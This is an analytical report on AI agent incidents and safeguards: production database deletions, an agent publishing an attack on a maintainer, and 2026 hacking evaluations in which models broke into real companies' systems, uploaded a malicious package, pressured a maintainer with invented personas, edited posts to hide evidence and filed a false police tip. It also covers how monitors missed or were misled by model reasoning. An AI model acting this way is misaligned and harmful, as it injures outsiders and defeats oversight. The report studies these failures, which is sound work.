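Setting narrow permissions takes work because somebody must predict what each task needs. People also forget permissions they granted long ago. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer using Kiro had "broader permissions than expected", so an intended safeguard was missing when the agent ran.

Separating test data from live data limits the damage even if no one predicts what the agent will do. An agent that can reach only a copy of a database can't destroy the original. Replit introduced this separation after Lemkin's loss. The credentials also have to be separate. PocketOS already had a separate test system, but the agent could read a file containing a token that worked on the live one.

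A sandbox can protect an agent's operator without protecting other people. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish to the open internet. Operators have much less reason to protect strangers from their agents than to protect their own files.

### Confirmation, undo and backups

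Many websites ask users to type a word such as DELETE before an irreversible step. This slows down a distracted person, but an agent can type the word as easily as any other text. Crane therefore wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message to the account's owner.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of this safeguard, called an oversight layer. One part monitors the agent's actions for any that need attention, and another lets a person reject an action or supply missing information. An approval step of this kind would have survived context compaction in Yue's case because it would have been part of the software rather than the conversation. But the oversight layer depends on human attention, and Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to understand, much as they ignore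 terms of service.

Approval also fails when someone turns it off or when the design leaves a way around it. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Railway's built-in agent is supposed to hold every destructive step for the user to review. Yet in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo complained that the agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked only to analyse a connection error. The complaint is brief and one-sided, and it does not rule out that the customer approved a step without noticing what it did.

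If nobody stops a deletion beforehand, the next best protection is time to reverse it. Before the PocketOS accident, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same command through the API had no such period. A Railway employee confirmed this in *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own.

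This difference made Railway's service unprepared for agents rather than misconfigured. The API worked as documented, and Abdelwahab says that automated scripts had long relied on it. But the 48-hour delay applied only in the part of the service that people used, which the agent bypassed by calling the API, as Bird's agent had bypassed the gym's booking page. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, so the server now marks the data as deleted and erases it only after the delay.

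Some actions can't be fully reversed. A blogger can take down an attack on a stranger, but readers will remember it. Chan and colleagues add that easy reversal may make developers and users less careful, because it moves the cost of their mistakes to whoever runs the recovery service. They suggest charging for recovery through insurance premiums or deductibles. They also note that a recovery system is useful to the company that builds it even if no other company has one, whereas many other safeguards need wide adoption.

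A backup works only if the agent cannot delete it together with the original. Crane pointed out that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its ordinary backups. But Railway also kept off-site backups in case of fires and hardware failures, and Abdelwahab says it keeps these whether or not a customer asks. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy because, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything newer. Much of the weekend's disruption therefore came from uncertainty about what still existed. Lemkin had the same problem when the agent told him that his data could not be recovered.

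### Speed limits and records

A rate limit caps how many operations an account can perform in a given time. It is crude, but it gives people time to step in. If Yue's email service had allowed an agent only ten deletions an hour, she could have walked to her computer and stopped it. A rate limit would not have saved PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request, so services also need to limit the kinds of action an account can take.

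Chan and colleagues also propose using rate limits to steer agents into a separate channel. A website could give this channel simpler pages and higher limits than the one for humans. The site's owner could then monitor agents separately, apply special rules to them, or close their channel in an emergency without shutting out people. This depends on agents preferring the separate channel. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that it might be too late to establish such channels once agents could use ordinary websites well.

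Operators also need a way to stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents about 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

Logs record what an agent did, when, and with which credentials. They do not prevent harm by themselves, but without them people have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents showed detailed records of their actions and reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a limit. The researchers relied on documents rather than tests, so they may have missed features that the makers never described.

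In Shambaugh's case, a full log would settle the main question of whether the operator told the agent what to say. Shambaugh could see what the agent did on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's programmers work, but not the agent's messages with its operator. The operator's statement does not help much. The operator wrote that they "did tell it what to say", probably meaning "didn't", since they deny it in the rest of the statement.

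### Identifying an agent and its operator

A website that receives a request may need to know whether software sent it, which company runs that software, and who is using it. Answering each question requires a different technique.

The oldest technique is a label, a short text that every browser sends to websites to name the program, but any program can send any text. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published both stable labels and the internet addresses they use, which websites can check. Six openly used Chrome-like labels and ordinary-looking addresses, so their visits resembled human ones. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

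A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The company that runs an agent signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which websites can use to check the signature but not to forge one. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has since been working on a common method. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from September, specifies where a company should publish its keys and how a request should point to them.

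A signature of this kind identifies the company but not the customer who set the task. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a person or organisation that can answer for it, as a licence plate links a car to its registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Privacy matters because the records could expose whistleblowers or help someone find a victim, and for this reason Chan and colleagues consider identity binding unsuitable for some uses.

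*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace an agent whose operator never registered it. Investigators place a distinctive piece of text called a canary where the agent will read it. The model's provider can then search its records for the text and find the account that received it. In tests, a fixed string worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. For operators who filter or reword what their agents read, the paper proposes canaries whose signal is in the meaning of the text, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task.

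Such a search might have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, but several companies would have had to cooperate. The operator had switched between models from different providers, so no one provider could see all of the agent's activity. If an operator runs the model on their own computer, there is no provider to ask.

Standards bodies have only recently taken up these problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). It also has a separate concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour is less mature than other parts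 of the field.

Identifying the agents would not have prevented any of the four deletions or outages, because everyone involved knew whose agent it was. Identification matters most to third parties like Shambaugh, who otherwise have nobody to complain to.

### Strain without a broken rule

Agents can also burden a public website without doing anything its software or rules forbid. The agents that flooded the wiki DSEWiki with edits did not have to break in, and a volunteer had to clean up after them.

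Matplotlib has a similar problem with contributions. Shambaugh says the project requires a human to be involved in new code partly to protect its volunteers' time. An operator can easily have an agent submit changes to dozens of projects, but a person still has to read each change. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the beginners' task than doing it would have taken, because it was meant to teach someone. An agent that completes such a task helps the project less than it appears to, even if the code is good.

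Website owners traditionally use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the file was meant for crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk. The developers of six of the 30 products in the index say that their crawlers respect it. Staufer and colleagues report that agents carrying out a user's task often ignore it, and that 16 products have no clear statement about it or about other aspects of web access. One product, Browser Use, is advertised as able to get around systems that block bots.

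Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent, defends this practice by comparing its assistant to a human one. It argues that if a person may visit a page, so may an assistant that the person sends. This is reasonable for a single page. But the site's owner pays for every request, and sites are built to handle the amount that people are willing to read. An assistant that can compare hundreds of shops in a few minutes increases traffic even if every visit is legitimate. The argument also doesn't justify hiding these visits, and Staufer and colleagues cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers with generic labels to evade blocks.

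DSEWiki and matplotlib show how agents can shift burdens from their users to volunteers, but two projects are too few to show how large the problem is across the internet. Site owners can respond by blocking suspicious visitors or making everyone prove that they are human, which inconveniences people who did nothing unusual. Signed requests and separate channels would let owners treat agents differently without inconveniencing those people.

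### Ordinary administrative errors?

Amazon says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the Kiro outage. Similar reasoning applies to PocketOS, where The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, pointed to the all-powerful token and the decision to store it among the company's code. Administrators have deleted live databases by mistake for as long as such databases have existed. On this view, agents are incidental to these accidents, and the remedy is better administration.

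Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error but had not. People do make such errors, which weakens the reply. The useful comparison is between error rates with and without AI tools for the same work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

Agents change how often a weak setting causes harm and how far the harm goes. They are persistent. Many programmers who found mismatched login details on a test system would have asked a colleague, whereas Crane's agent searched other files for a token. Abdelwahab says that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and can make matters worse. His view of people is generous, but the contrast fits what happened in Crane's case.

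Agents also use access that people forget they have granted. A busy employee is unlikely to find a token in an unrelated file they have no reason to open, but an agent can find it by searching the whole computer in seconds. Many careless settings, including the missing check in the gym's software, have survived because nobody came across them.

Speed matters less than the nine seconds at PocketOS suggest, because a human's command would have deleted the volume just as fast. Speed does matter when harm builds up over many steps and someone is trying to intervene, as Yue was, or when one person runs several agents and cannot watch them all.

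The administrative view is mostly right about the remedy for the deletions, but it wrongly implies that the risk is unchanged. Keeping settings that were tolerable with human users may now be negligent in the everyday sense, whatever courts decide. Operators should assume that an agent will find any credential it can reach. Service owners have a stronger duty when they invite agents to use their services. Crane notes that Railway was promoting a connection for AI agents the day before his database was deleted, while its API still deleted volumes immediately.

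The attack on Shambaugh does not fit the administrative view. No access token was too broad, and every setting was as the operator intended. The operator had deliberately let the agent write and publish without review. If Shambaugh's estimate of the odds is right, the fault lay in the combination of a combative instruction file, a model that acted on it and an operator who did not want to be consulted.

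### What case reports leave out

Nobody has published the number of tasks that agents completed without incident in the same months, so these accidents don't show how often agents fail. Such failures could be very rare, or the five known ones could be a small sample of many. Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in both the PocketOS and Melbourne gym cases. That could reflect a fault in the model, but it could equally reflect how many people used it.

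The known cases also probably overrepresent prominent victims and sudden, visible losses. Lemkin is a well-known investor, Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and Shambaugh's story was the first of its kind to become famous. A deleted database is more newsworthy than an altered spreadsheet that nobody notices for months.

Nearly every account comes from someone with a stake in the incident. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, Railway wants customers to trust it with their data, and MJ Rathbun's operator had good reason to play down their own part. When these parties admit something against their interest, as Railway did about its API, the admission deserves more weight than their explanations of what others did wrong.

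Later accounts of these incidents contain errors too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although the data was recovered. The AI Incident Database's title for Yue's case says that the agent "tried" to delete her emails, while TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200. Shambaugh found that an article about him in the technology magazine Ars Technica contained quotations he had never written, and the magazine admitted that AI had fabricated them.

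An agent's explanation of its own actions cannot replace independent evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. The model generated this text afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, so it may be only a plausible reconstruction rather than the confession Crane calls it. Agents can also be wrong about the systems they have just damaged, as the Replit agent was when it made a false statement about recovery.

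Even an accurate account of an accident would not show how much the model and its environment each contributed. To find out, someone would have to rebuild the environment and run the task many times, which requires records that usually only the companies involved have.

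## Laboratory tests that reached real systems

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that agents being tested had acted on computers, websites or people outside the test. These cases are easier to study than accidents in ordinary use because whoever ran the test had usually chosen the task, written the instructions and kept a transcript of each run.

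### Four exercises with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester invents a scenario, hides a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine in a simulated network, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The firm Irregular built these exercises for Anthropic.

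Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and neither knew. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, as is usual in such tests, but they had received normal safety training.

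No prompt specified which systems were in scope. The prompts described the environment but set no rule, so when the description was false, nothing in the instructions told a model to leave other people's computers alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

In four of the exercises, a model got into a real organisation's systems. In a fuller account on 9 September, Anthropic counted seven harmful runs, each involving 10 to 34 hours of active work.

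Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target without success for most of the session, then searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, it described the website and its users as real. It continued anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned whether anyone had authorised the attack.

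In four separate runs, a model mistook the same real company for the fictional one in the exercise, extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, the model also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. Irregular had chosen the fictional name, so the exercise itself caused part of the confusion. But sharing that name did not make the real company an authorized target, and a human tester who had noticed real customers would have had an obvious reason to ask before continuing.

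Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

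The model needed an account to publish the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to register the email address. It spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number and tried to obtain money to pay for one. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. When outside computers began installing the package, the model treated them in its reasoning as scripted actors.

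Fifteen outside systems ran the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then assumed neighbouring machines were targets set up for other contestants, broke into one, downloaded files and left a remote-control script there. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped, though later re-runs suggested that it stopped partly by luck.

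An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to behaving well. It had accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command for giving up failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried the command seven more times. It also looked for other ways in, entered a third party's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It considered that it might be attacking an unrelated party in about 1% of its reasoning passages, but it never questioned whether it had permission.

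In three of the four cases, the model went outside the simulated network after its intended target had become unreachable or had yielded nothing. Its only objective was to get the flag, and once it had no way to do that inside the network, strangers' computers were the only places left to search. Experiments with impossible tasks had already shown agents trying increasingly drastic methods. A working way to give up would very likely have prevented the harm in the Opus 4.6 case, so both the harness and the open connection contributed to that harm.

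Responsibility is simpler to divide here than in Melbourne, where one party had the foresight and another had the control. Anthropic trained the models, set the task and wrote the prompts, and it shared control of the environment with Irregular. Either company could have checked the connection before the first run. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but it also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. It withdrew that assessment of the incidents in September, after concluding that the models had also read the evidence with a bias towards continuing and acted recklessly.

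Nearly everything public about these cases comes from Anthropic. The company has released the transcript of the PyPI run, and it signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. The September report is also more damaging to Anthropic than the July one, which did not mention the deleted account. This makes it more credible than self-reports usually are.

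### A test with internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the access was meant to give agents the tools a real attacker would have.

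The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise in 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used accounts for several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's reasoning referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

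The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempts, though it says some actions had limited effects. It also acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance. The maintainer also lost time, as Shambaugh did when an agent submitted code to matplotlib.

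AISI's instructions had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. The institute says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. It was relying on implied terms, as an employer does with a human worker, and in most runs this was enough. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made it look as if the exercise had no solution within the rules. But agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

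Mythos 5 behaved worse in some respects here than in Anthropic's exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or work with other agents in any of its four incidents. In AISI's test, besides the edited posts, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's agents had each worked alone, while AISI ran several at once with internet access, so one could leave something online for another to find. A model's record in one environment may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in a new environment that offers more options.

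The case also shows that correcting a setting is not always enough. Anthropic could remove access that it had never wanted to give, but AISI's agents needed access to download tools. AISI therefore had to restrict what the agents could do with it and monitor them while they worked. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

### OpenAI and Meta

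The July incident at OpenAI differed from both because the agents got past the isolation of their test environment themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they reached live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded private code. TechSpot reports that they also compromised accounts at four other online services. OpenAI had overlooked several earlier warning signs, and when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff decided the test did not need to stop.

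Meta blamed a misconfiguration for the break-in it disclosed in August. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes this case, like the other three, as one in which the prompt had asked only for a cybersecurity evaluation. The misconfiguration explains how the model could reach another company, but not why it attacked that company.

### A false tip about a murder

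Hacking exercises ask for break-ins, but a task that had nothing to do with hacking also led to a smaller incident. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case.

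The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If a detective had read it, it could have wasted hours of work and given the victim's family false hope.

The website had no flaw to repair. A tip form has to accept messages from strangers, and extra checks might discourage real witnesses. Anthropic, which ran the test, was much better placed to prevent the harm. It had sent a model to act on live pages whose owners had not agreed to take part, and many web pages exist mainly to collect form submissions. It could have used copies of the pages, or software that blocked the final submission.

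The tip was one of a set of cases that Anthropic published on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- evading the limits of a tool for fetching webpages
- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server

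Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases to be much less severe than the break-ins and to have had minimal impact. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given. Bird's agent worked around the gym's booking rules in much the same way.

### Searching for more cases

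OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in on 21 July led Anthropic to look for and find its own. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and identified three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs were harmful, or about 1 in 23,500.

The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained the Opus 4.6 case from January, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs.

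Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. An AI reviewer can also be misled by the transcript it reads. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, when tried on the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The wider search used a different procedure and did catch that incident, but it might have missed a subtler one.

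The result also depends on how serious a harm had to be to count. A search that finds nothing else as bad as a break-in can leave many lesser harms unreported. Anthropic's October cases appeared a month after the wider search.

### What the rates can and cannot tell

The same few events produce very different rates, depending on what they are divided by.

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
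| Harmful runs in Anthropic's first review: 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents in the same review: 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Harmful runs after the wider search: 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's runs with actions outside the exercise: 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| The same, Mythos 5 only: 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

These figures don't measure how likely an agent at ordinary work is to break into a stranger's computer. The models had instructions to hack something and lacked the usual filters, which Anthropic says would have blocked the break-ins. Anthropic also points out that hacking tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers repeat them many thousands of times.

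Anthropic's average of 1 in 23,500 also doesn't show how widely the risk varied between runs. A model that finds the flag where the tester put it has no reason to look elsewhere. In most of the harmful runs, the model was stuck and the connection happened to be open, so the rate among such runs must be higher than the average. Four of the six harmful runs in the first review came from a single exercise with a badly chosen company name, so the review might have found only two if the name had been different.

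AISI's much higher figure comes from one unusually permissive test over four days. The test is more useful for comparing models, because all seven attempted the same kind of challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while the other six models did so in one of their 79 runs combined. This difference suggests that something particular to Mythos 5 contributed. The other models' individual results are less informative, because five of them had only 44 runs between them.

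Laboratory rates could also understate the problem in ordinary use. An agent at work usually has internet access and real accounts because its operator wants it to have them. People now give agents so many tasks that even a tiny rate could produce many incidents, and few users keep transcripts or search them. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing. Anthropic thinks the misconduct in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for break-ins, but the false tip shows that an agent can mislead strangers without any such instruction.

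### How long the harm went unnoticed

| Case | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic found first | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | Police learned of it on 7 October 2026 |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before it started looking for incidents. It then found three in a day and wrote to the affected organisations three days later. Before the search, it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it had just run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic says its security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

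AISI was faster partly by luck. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because no system was monitoring the agents themselves. An agent with less noticeable network activity could have continued for longer.

The victims were less able to notice the harm. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip for 81 days. People who do not know they have been harmed cannot change their passwords, warn their customers or complain. In cases like these, whoever holds the transcripts, here the developer or the tester, has to be responsible for looking for the harm and reporting it.

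PyPI did better than any of them. Its security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and nobody needed to know that an AI had uploaded it. Operators of public software registries expect some strangers to upload malware, so PyPI already had a defence that worked against an agent. However, PyPI learned who was behind the package only when Anthropic went through its own records.

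## Re-running the incidents: was the environment or the model at fault?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the break-ins by its models to be closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and then asked them to attack a target, so they "arguably reasonably" assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target did not prove that anything had gone wrong. The newest of the three models also stopped when it recognised a real company, which suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

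Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, still treats the misconfiguration as the immediate cause but adds two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they are doing) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could lead to harm). The company also said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because its only evidence was what the models said they believed. AISI had been more careful about its own incident. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute said in August that it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

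The revision matters because a fault in the environment needs a different fix from a fault in the model. If false information about their surroundings misled the models, correct information should have stopped them. If they would have carried on anyway, closing the connection protects the public from that test, but the same model could still do harm elsewhere.

### Five ways to examine a run

Each run left a transcript in which the model's written reasoning alternates with its actions. Anthropic's researchers began by reading the reasoning, although models do not write down everything that influences them.

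They also asked follow-up questions. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and recorded the answer. The answer often depended on the wording, such as whether the question was "What's going on?" or "Are you connected to the real internet?"

To see how the evidence looked without the preceding history, the researchers showed single outputs from the model's tools, each to a fresh copy of the same model, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system.

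The most informative method was resampling, in which the researchers restarted a model at a chosen action, changed something it had just read, and let it continue many times. When a re-run lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. If changing the text changed what the model did, the text had influenced its behavior. The weakness is that a restarted model continues from everything in the transcript up to that point, including any harm already done.

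Finally, they measured activity inside the network. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a pattern of activity into a paragraph of text, though the text can include invented details. Another, the template lens, scores how closely a pattern resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word, but it can only score single words.

Language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. It also says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That preference is strange, because in July Anthropic took written reasoning at face value and reached a verdict it had to revise. Resampling should count for more than either in judging what would have stopped a model, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself.

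### Mythos 5

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the tool outputs from the PyPI run probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. It described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions, and didn't address whether it was real after the remaining 27%.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The fresh copies were asked a direct question and had none of the context that made a simulation likely. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation shouldn't change their mind over one realistic detail. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its internet is fake, and each detail is four times as likely on the real internet as on a fake one. After one such detail, it should still be 96% sure. But after five, if the details are independent, it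 should be about 91% sure that the internet is real. A good simulation would imitate many details at once, so they are not fully independent, but this should only slow the change.

Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, around action 1,400. It jumped back to about 40% after the harness summarised the transcript for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text influenced the answers at least as much as the evidence did.

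Anthropic then tested whether better evidence would have changed the model's behavior. The researchers restarted it at action 67, just before it committed to its plan, and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, to what it had just read. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one re-run, it wrote that the package registry looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and continued anyway.

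When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the computer at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model did not upload the package by its original route in any re-run, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so.

When the last thing the model read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs. When three of its own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been taking it. This is worrying for anyone who states the limits only once, at the start of a long task. Yue's email agent had lost her instruction altogether, but here the instruction was still in the context and the model's recent activity outweighed it.

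Mythos 5's answers were unreliable, but this evidence does not prove that it knew the truth and hid it. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. It conceded possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. The autoencoder described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated in its written reasoning. But Anthropic considers the internal measurements inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Whatever the model believed, the resampling result still shows that its actions barely respond to strong evidence that they may hurt someone, which makes it unsafe.

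### Opus 4.7 and the research model

When asked follow-up questions during its attack, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It guessed that the organisers of the exercise had arranged this with the company. When the researchers asked who exactly had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

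More evidence that the company was real made little difference. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in 69% of unaltered re-runs, and in 67% when the researchers inserted a registration record showing that the company was years old. Evidence about permission had a large effect. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

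The July explanation fits this case fairly well, because one sentence about scope would probably have prevented the attack. But the model was also reckless. It had recognised real customers' data and needed only to ask who owned the site or whether it had permission. In re-runs of the key moments, it did so just 1.5% of the time.

The internal research model was the one that had given Anthropic hope in July, because it had at least investigated whether its internet was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and ran tests. A fresh copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had read only 31% of it that way. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model again concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

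The model's decision to stop was also fragile. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance. If the reasoning that failed once kept failing, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time.

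This model would readily have given up if its instructions had allowed it to. The researchers changed the instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every re-run, it ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target had disappeared. This is strong evidence against the view that the model will do anything to reach its goal, and it shows how much harm a badly designed exercise can add.

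### AISI's re-runs

AISI investigated its own incident separately. Järviniemi and colleagues took the transcript in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and cut it just before the model submitted the code. They had the run up to that point summarized, then made up to 16 edits to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then either continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or answered questions about the maintainer.

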